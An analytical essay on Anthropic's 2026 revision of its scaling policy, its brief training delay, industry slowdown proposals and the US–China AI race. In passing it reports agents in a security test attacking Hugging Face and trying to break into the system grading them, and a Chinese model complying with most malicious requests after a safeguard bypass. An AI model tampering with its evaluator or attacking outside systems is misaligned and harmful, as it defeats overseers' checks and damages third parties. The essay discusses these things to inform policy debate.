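In February 2026 Anthropic applied the argument about replaceable employees to itself. Since 2023 it had promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell short. It withdrew that promise, arguing that less careful developers would carry on without it. This is the race-to-safety argument, now written into a document the company uses to make decisions, and some evidence about it emerged over the next ten months.

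### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first document of its kind from an AI company, in September 2023. If a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help somebody make a biological weapon, the policy required Anthropic to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic switched on Level 3 in May 2025. This level included filters to block requests for help with such weapons and tighter protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined and hoped to define them later.

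Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic itself described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic damage until it had adequate safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the company would pause.

The promise always had an exception. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many outsiders still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

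### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments are fairly modest: to keep its existing safeguards, publish a set of safety goals, and report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The industry list is much more demanding and includes security that could stop most state-backed thieves. Anthropic says it cannot commit to that list on its own.

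Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as those that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
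| Strong evidence that every competitor at this level can show that it has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Anything else | No delay, though it will try to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar |

Anthropic will usually be in the bottom row. American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so it will seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead, and it can't easily see how well its rivals' safeguards work. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack this information.

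Williams and Freund describe the change as a shift in Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from a high standard, which it could lower if competitors didn't match it. It now starts from a lower standard, which it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two rules might produce much the same behaviour if every company knew exactly what the others were doing. When nobody knows, Anthropic would have stopped under the old rule but will carry on under the new one.

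The Geneva Protocol on poison gas also bound its members only towards one another. But an army knows when it has been attacked with gas, and an AI company has no such way of noticing that a rival has skipped a safety test.

### A prediction about rivals

Anthropic's stated reason is that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. It admits that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

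So Anthropic gave up its promise because of a forecast. It had some grounds for the forecast, since several competitors were close behind and the US government had shown little interest in safety rules. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of its main rivals, had safety policies broadly like its own, and the existing exception already covered the possibility that those companies would abandon their policies.

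Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, explained why Anthropic didn't keep the promise and use the exception if it had to. He said that under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to stop, so everyone involved had a reason to find that it hadn't. He had felt this pressure himself, he said, although he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

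Karnofsky also expected a long period in which the company could neither show that its models were safe nor convince others that they were dangerous. Anthropic (2026) gave an example when it announced the new version. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study finished. Karnofsky thought that a company that stopped at that point would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and hire people.

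I think this is a good argument against letting a company judge whether its own model has crossed a line that requires a pause. It is a weaker argument against setting such a line, because someone outside the company could be the judge. Anthropic replied that no well-established organisation did such work. Williams and Freund answered that Anthropic could help create one.

They disliked the change at first, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and because a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger. As they studied it, they came to favor it on balance, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything in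 return.

### What a paused company would lose

How much influence a company loses by pausing depends on how long it pauses. When it stops training new models, it still has its current models, customers and researchers. For a few months, its models would still be close to the best available. After two years, most customers would probably have left, taking much of the research money with them. Even CA23, a severe critic of Anthropic, accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. A long pause by a leading company would also bring some influence by attracting a great deal of attention, but nobody has tried one.

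The claim about safety research is weaker. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made the best case that this research needs strong models to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much, whereas today's are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes another year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. If that is right, a company that stopped now would have plenty to work on and could keep doing useful research until its models were badly outdated.

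Some dangers may appear only in more capable systems, and a company with old models couldn't study those dangers in its own systems. But it wouldn't have to build the new systems itself to study them. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, doesn't train frontier models, yet in 2026 it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents and examined Anthropic's internal data. Such work depends on companies giving outsiders access, which puts researchers in a weak position, and companies would be less willing to give access to a paused competitor than to a nonprofit.

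### Copying and speeding up

Some evidence supports Anthropic's hope of raising standards elsewhere, which Amodei calls the race to the top. OpenAI published a framework similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did the same in May 2024. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Some have added comparable filters against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks in their laws.

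It is harder to say how much of this would have happened anyway. Karnofsky had worked with METR in 2023 to develop and promote the idea, so Anthropic wasn't the only source. In May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments to publish such frameworks, so government pressure must explain part of the spread. According to CA23, Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, which counts for more coming from a critic.

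Most of the measures that other companies copied required little sacrifice, however. Writing a framework takes some staff time and filters annoy some customers, but neither makes a company fall behind its competitors. Anthropic had also hoped that when its models reached a danger threshold, its evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. It now says this mostly didn't happen.

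Amodei encourages this copying by asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much recruits care. That mistake would do little harm if the practice is a good one.

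Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races at once, one to better safety practices and one to superintelligence. He thinks the safety practices are still woefully inadequate, so they don't make up for the race to superintelligence. He adds that Anthropic doesn't need to lead, since Amodei admits that the race to the top works to some extent even when Anthropic is behind.

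Nobody has measured how much Anthropic speeds up other companies, but its own progress has sped up. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated in the autumn of 2026 that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the gain to help from AI. Rivals that see this have good reason to hurry.

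Rough numbers can illustrate how much the effect on rivals matters. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley supposes that the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and 60% if somebody else does, and concludes that stopping alone would be a bad bet. But Anthropic can't be sure of getting there first. If it has a one-in-three chance of doing so, racing gives about a 67% chance of a good outcome, compared with 60% if it stops.

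The gain is then 7 percentage points, not 20. It disappears if competition from Anthropic makes every company hurry enough to lower the chance of a good outcome by 7 points, and doubles if Anthropic's example raises that chance by the same amount. On these numbers, Anthropic's effect on its competitors matters as much as its own chance of winning, but the February policy covers only what happens if the others carry on.

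### The call to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were requesting coordinated restraint, which they could do without asking their own employers to stop first.

Amodei borrowed their phrase for his September essay, where he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, during a security test in July, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to break into the system grading them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions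 of dollars of damage.

He proposed that outside evaluators get permanent, employee-like access to every frontier developer, much as some regulators work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The evaluators had begun work by November.

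The presence of evaluators doesn't in itself slow a company down, so this step is little evidence of whether a developer could viably slow down before its rivals. It does address the problem Anthropic conceded in February, that companies can't see one another's safeguards. If OpenAI and Google also admitted evaluators, each company could check whether the others were keeping an agreement. Until they do, the step makes Anthropic easier to trust but gives it no information about its rivals.

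*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, agreed with Amodei within hours, as did Elon Musk. They gave up nothing by agreeing, but people who thought coordination was hopeless would hardly have expected it.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked for legislation that would require frontier developers to assess the risks of each new model and submit it to outside testing, and would let the government block training or releases that were too dangerous. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

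Amodei still rejected a general pause. He denied that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but that is hard to reconcile with the company's February policy. There, the company said it would not promise to pause because careful developers must not fall behind careless ones. RogerDearnaley, who defends Anthropic, describes its aim in almost exactly the words that Amodei rejects.

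Amodei's promise to stop if he came to believe AI could not be built safely is easier to reconcile with the policy. If nobody can build it safely, a careful company in the lead is no better than a careless one, and Anthropic gives up nothing by stopping. But Karnofsky expects a long period of ambiguity, which would make it hard to know when to stop.

### The six-week delay

The November essay also described a unilateral delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it hadn't made enough progress by January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. Some news stories, such as *Anthropic is pausing the release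 of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), described a pause in releases, but the passage StanislavKrym quotes from the essay is about training.

Nine months after refusing to promise a pause, Anthropic paused briefly with no agreement in place. The February policy did not forbid this. But when a company promises a pause, competitors and governments know in advance what it will do, and breaking the promise is embarrassing, whereas Anthropic can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes.

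Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" for companies that are so close together. Lifland, who wants a much longer slowdown, uses his colleagues' model to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. Both could be right, because the next model may reach customers six weeks late, which reduces sales, while the research behind it continues almost as before.

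Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research, a less noticed commitment that may matter more. Lifland estimates that keeping the wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The legal minimum of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

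Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Someone else replied that an insider would expose such a public lie. The embedded evaluators should be able to settle this by comparing training plans from before and after the decision, if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

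Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence against the claim that investors will punish a company for slowing down, because it covers only one day's trading and the shares had been on the market for less than two weeks. The essay announcing the decision also asked Congress for rules that would slow Anthropic's competitors as well.

A leading company slowed by a few weeks and came to no obvious harm, so the claim that nobody can slow first is too strong. This does not show that a company could slow by a year. Amodei thinks the Chinese developers, who are 6 to 12 months behind, limit how long a delay can last. It is too early to tell whether the delay will lead any other company to slow down.

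### Agreeing on what to limit

On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

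Such an agreement needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as someone choosing between eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a perplexity that no company could go below without showing that it was ready.

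Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. After pretraining, companies improve their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. This can make a model far better at programming without making it any better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

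If Kaplan is right, the limit would slow one kind of progress and speed up another, which would be an example of a badly designed restraint backfiring. It isn't an argument against coordinated restraint in general, and Kaplan didn't offer it as one. By publishing the figures, he also gave a competitor some information about Anthropic's models. The two companies were at least arguing over how to measure a limit, whereas in February Anthropic had treated agreement among developers as a distant hope.

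### Who gains from going slower

Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A company in the lead gains if everybody slows down and the order stays the same. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but he didn't think the AI industry should police itself. Trent wrote that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", meaning it keeps competitors out. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

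Anthropic also had a commercial reason to reject unilateral restraint in February, since dropping the promise meant it would not have to stop selling better models while its rivals continued. In September it had another commercial reason to favour coordinated restraint. These motives don't show that its arguments were wrong, but they are reasons to look closely at what it proposed.

The rules Anthropic proposed in mid-2026 would apply only to developers of models that could cause a catastrophe, according to The Decoder. A law designed to protect the leading companies would instead be expensive for small companies and easy on large ones. Under the proposal, each developer would have to hire at least one independent evaluator, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from choosing the most lenient. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in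 most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both points. The waiting period would most hurt whichever company had the strongest unreleased model.

These details weaken the charge of capture but don't refute it. A newcomer that reached the frontier would have to pay for evaluators, strong security and government approval before it had earned much, and regulators would probably rely on the leading companies' experts to design the tests. The delay may also have helped Anthropic's reputation, because it came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

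Williams and Freund had criticized Anthropic from the other side, writing that if only collective action can keep AI safe, Anthropic should by its own logic be pressing harder for strong regulation. The November proposals partly address that criticism.

Most of the decisions remain inside the company. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and one other officer judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway. That is a sensible precaution, because a company under commercial pressure will find that argument easy to believe. But the policy requires outside review only for highly capable models, and only when the public version of the risk report leaves out too much for readers to judge it themselves.

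## The American lead over China

If every American AI company slowed down by the same amount, none would lose ground to another, but all might lose ground to China. Amodei told CBS News in September 2026 that this was the "toughest dilemma" in his slowdown proposal, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Amodei treats China as a limit on how far restraint can go, while others treat it as a reason to reject restraint altogether.

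### The case for staying ahead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. Authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to watch and repress everyone else, and powerful AI could do that work instead. AI could also upset the military balance, because a government could deploy a new model's abilities within weeks. The paper's example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds flaws in software and combines them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese company had built it first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. A Chinese security analyst quoted in the paper saw the same danger for China, writing that it was still sharpening its swords while America had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun".

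Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. By 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any results of safety tests. When American government testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence about misuse and openness, but weaker evidence about which country would keep control of a very advanced system, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to the American company OpenAI.

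In January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on, according to *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* (Puel, 2026). By September he thought democracies could slow down, but only by the length of their lead. His reason, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), was that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and if they survived, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

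On this view, a lead also makes caution possible. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, that every month of lead would matter for safety because countries in a tight race would abandon caution. Amodei made a similar argument in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk. If America and China were neck and neck, he said, it would be rational for both to keep pushing forward, and almost nothing would stop them.

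American politicians often argue that America must stay ahead of China without adding that its lead leaves room for caution. In September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that America could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that companies should answer for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. In November he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the lead is eight months, Amodei's reasoning allows up to eight months of extra caution, while Johnson's allows none. But the need to stay ahead of China does not imply that companies should regulate themselves.

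### How long the lead is

To express the lead in months, researchers look up when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. If an American model reached it in March and a Chinese one in July, China is four months behind.

In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called probably the most capable Chinese model. Moonshot claimed it performed about as well as the best American models, McGuire notes in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Analysts thought it could narrow the American lead to weeks (Shen 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). A week after the release, the American and British governments published their own tests of its hacking ability in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored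 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Broader estimates fall between a few months and a year. In May, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". A Mozilla report, described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, estimated that Chinese models anybody can download were four months behind. Amodei estimated the lead at 6 to 12 months in November. Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index as finding a difference of only 2.7% in overall performance.

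Models with similar average scores can differ greatly in ability. If two models score 95% and 97% on a test that has become easy, we learn little about how they would compare on a harder one, such as breaking into a computer. Estimates based on released models also leave out the ones that companies keep private. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and it thinks Chinese companies have begun to hold back their best models too. A reasonable estimate of the American lead is four to twelve months in general ability, with a wider lead in hacking.

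Being months ahead in AI doesn't translate directly into power. Bauschard points out that one country can have the better model while the other has more robots, factories or trained engineers, and that a drone needs minerals, components and a supply chain as well as software. McDonald and Burrows, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that using AI on a large scale matters far more than having the most powerful model. Anthropic partly agrees and warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. But a large lead in finding software flaws could be dangerous even without factories.

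### Chips and copying

The American lead in chips is much larger than the lead in models. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmaking is "probably many years behind". In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

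American law limits that access. The best Nvidia chip Chinese companies can buy with a licence is the H200, and Bessent says they have ordered few because China wants to build up its own industry. In November the Commerce Department also restricted exports to foreign data centres that rent out "significant volumes" of computing power to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

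Chinese companies stay within a year of the frontier despite this shortage. Anthropic attributes this to their talent, but also to smuggled or rented chips and to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. It uses this explanation to argue for stricter controls.

The same evidence weakens the rule that America can slow only by the length of its lead. If a follower depends partly on copying, it also slows when the leader does. Suppose the American lead is eight months and half of Chinese progress comes from copying. If American companies slow by eight months, Chinese companies slow by four, so half the lead remains. America would have to slow by sixteen months to lose all of it. This extra time is limited because Chinese companies could spend the first months catching up with American models that already exist, though copying cannot take them past the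 leader.

### What China is trying to build

The race-to-safety argument also depends on the assumption that China is trying to build superintelligence, or soon would be. China's published plans are mostly about other things. The government's main AI plan, AI+, is about using AI throughout the economy. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, it doesn't mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Nor has the government brought the country's computing power together in one place, which a serious state project would need to do.

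Funding also suggests an American lead. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that does want to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion, including the proceeds of its share sale, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the Chinese strategy as "fast follow". China would accept being one or two years behind in models while it catches up in chips, and would try to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. Alexander infers that Chinese leaders mostly don't believe in superintelligence, because otherwise they would not be so relaxed about being second.

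China is still competing for the lead. In 2017 its government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and it has since put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have also said they want to build AGI. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army is buying commercial models to coordinate drone swarms and help with hacking. Published plans can also mislead, as the Soviet Union's signature on the germ weapons treaty did.

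So the evidence for the rival premise is strong for some kinds of AI and weak for others. China will very probably have models as good as today's American ones within about a year, whatever America does, and its army will use them. There is much less evidence that China would soon build superintelligence if America stopped trying to. But Chinese leaders could change their minds if America seemed close to succeeding, much as Stalin gave the atomic bomb the highest priority only after Hiroshima.

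### How companies promoted the race

American companies were warning about a Chinese AI project before there was much sign of one. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The physicists who feared a German bomb in 1939 had better evidence and no commercial motive.

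Transformer describes how companies have invoked competition with China since 2018. That year Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put America behind China. The data company Scale AI and the software company Palantir cited the threat of China to argue for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts. In 2024 a campaign website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission on the government's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its request for looser copyright rules. Lawfare quotes a technology lobbyist who argued that differing state laws would slow America down in the race.

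Chip policy can test how seriously people take the race. Alexander observes that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, also favoured selling advanced chips to China, which would help China far more than the rules would. Sacks answers that America wins if the world, including China, depends on American technology. Anthropic has consistently opposed such sales, so its position on China is at least coherent, but it also competes with Chinese companies whose models are much cheaper.

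Advocates with something to sell can still be right. Altman had little evidence for his claim in 2017, but several Chinese companies are now close to the frontier. The history gives more reason to doubt that every rule helps China than to doubt that China is a competitor.

### What safety rules would cost

Alexander tried to estimate how much safety rules would reduce the American lead. He looked at bills such as California's SB 53, which require large developers to publish a safety policy, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find. He estimated that the testing would cost about $25 million for a model that costs at least $25 billion to train, or about 0.1%. People who worked at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the cost to about 1%. He added another 1% for rules campaigners were likely to ask for next, such as outside audits and location checks on chips.

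At the time, America had roughly ten times as much computing power as China. A 2% increase in costs would reduce the effective advantage to about 9.8 times. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage is worth one or two years. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, the rules would set America back three to six days.

Selling advanced chips freely to China would shorten the American lead far more. Alexander cites a projection that it would cut the American advantage from at least 10 times to about 2 times, a loss of 8 to 17 months by the same conversion. Safety rules might even lengthen the lead, since they make companies protect their data centres against spies.

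His estimates are rough, but the rules would cause little delay even if he were wrong by a factor of five. His estimates don't cover stronger measures, such as the legal waiting period that Amodei proposed in November, which Lifland expects to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That would use up between a sixth and a third of a lead of 6 to 12 months if China does not slow down as well. America could accept such a delay, but it could not do so many times.

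### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each team gets a capability at random and then chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus precaution is highest wins. The chance that its AI is safe equals its level of precaution, so a winner with a level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe.

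Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. It values another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins safely if *e* is 0, but thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a catastrophe if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses precaution *s*, the follower can either let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower, or win by cutting its own precaution to just below *s* − *d*, which is worth about *s* − *d*. The follower will let the leader win if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. So the leader can choose a precaution level as high as *d*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, and still win.

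At *e* = 1 the formula gives Amodei's rule, and the leader can spend exactly the length of its lead on safety. At *e* = 0.5 it can spend twice that long, because the follower is less desperate to win and won't take such large risks. The hostility in the formula is the follower's, so how far America can slow down depends partly on how much China's leaders would fear an American victory.

Measures that lengthen the lead can therefore defeat their own purpose if they also increase that fear. If stricter chip controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised Chinese hostility from 0.5 to 0.8, the amount of precaution America could take would fall slightly, from 0.4 to 0.375.

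The chance of a catastrophe also depends on the number of teams and what they know. The table gives the average chance when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, assuming that each team chooses its best response to the others and that, when capabilities are known, the leader takes as much precaution as it can without falling behind.

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every capability |
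|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Adding teams increases the danger because the best two are then usually closer together. The average gap between them falls from a third with two teams to a sixth with five.

More surprisingly, knowing how far each team has got makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows the race is close can see that a small cut in its precautions will decide it, whereas a team that knows nothing improves its chance of winning only slightly by cutting them. With two teams and a hostility of 0.5, the leader has to cut its precautions whenever it is less than 0.5 ahead, which happens in three races out of four. This is a reason to be cautious about publishing exactly how far each country has got, but not to hide precautions, because rivals cannot agree to be careful unless each can see what the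 other is doing.

The percentages depend on the assumption that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a catastrophe, so they are not forecasts. The assumptions that matter more for policy are that the winner takes everything, that teams can't make agreements, that capability is a matter of luck, so a team that is behind can't buy more chips, and that every team judges the danger correctly. If second place is worth a lot, teams have less reason to take risks. If one team thinks the danger is imaginary, it will take more risks than the formula predicts, and the careful team will have less room for caution.

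### Whether the race defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. A country races because it expects the winner to gain a decisive military advantage. But if that is true and its rival knows it, three dangers follow. The rival may attack before the other country wins. Both sides may hurry so much that they lose control of the technology. A few people in the winning country may gain so much power that courts and elections can no longer restrain them, destroying the democracy the race was meant to protect.

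The paper concludes that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side is better off racing no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers that both hold back, and races only because it fears the other will.

Some invented values illustrate how much trust would be enough. Suppose it is worth 90 to America if both countries hold back. Racing while China holds back is worth 75, because America would probably win but might lose control. If both race, the value is 50, and if only China races, it is 40. America should then hold back if it thinks the chance that China will do so is above 40%. At 40%, either choice is worth 60 on average. If racing alone were worth 95, America should race even if it were certain that China would hold back.

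The Soviet Union did not attack America between 1945 and 1949, when only America had atomic bombs, so a country losing a race may simply try to catch up. But America had few bombs in those years, and they did not threaten to settle the contest permanently. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were nearing AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the companies' work.

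Another reply is that Chinese leaders don't seem to believe in a decisive advantage, so they have no reason to start a war over one. If so, war is less likely, but there is also much less reason to think China is racing towards superintelligence.

Anthropic expects the competition to continue without a finish line. It thinks America could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would give the country time to work on safety and a stronger negotiating position. Such a lead addresses the danger of a close race better than the danger of war. A lead long enough to allow two years of caution would alarm China much more than a lead of a few months. America could reduce that alarm by showing that it was using the time for safety, but China would need a way to verify this.

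### Beijing's reaction

In his September essay, Amodei asked for cooperation with China and tighter controls on the chips it can buy. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need for cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

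Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told Qi that the American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Two months later, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, which is some evidence against him, though the delay was short. The researcher Zhou Mi said that Americans always assume other countries will do to them what they would do to others.

State media chose these experts, so their comments are evidence of what Beijing wanted people to hear, not of what its leaders privately think. Their complaint is still reasonable, because a leading country that offers a joint slowdown while restricting the follower's access to chips is asking the follower to accept second place. In the race model's terms, such an offer raises the follower's hostility. Amodei could answer that without the chip controls, America would have no lead to use for safety work.

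A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman still endorsed cooperation, saying that countries should develop AI together for everyone's benefit and that vicious competition served nobody. At the White House later that month, Xi Jinping urged that AI stay "under human control", while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

### The incident hotline and the military pledge

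That summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026). The two governments did agree to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold more talks in November, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). By mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

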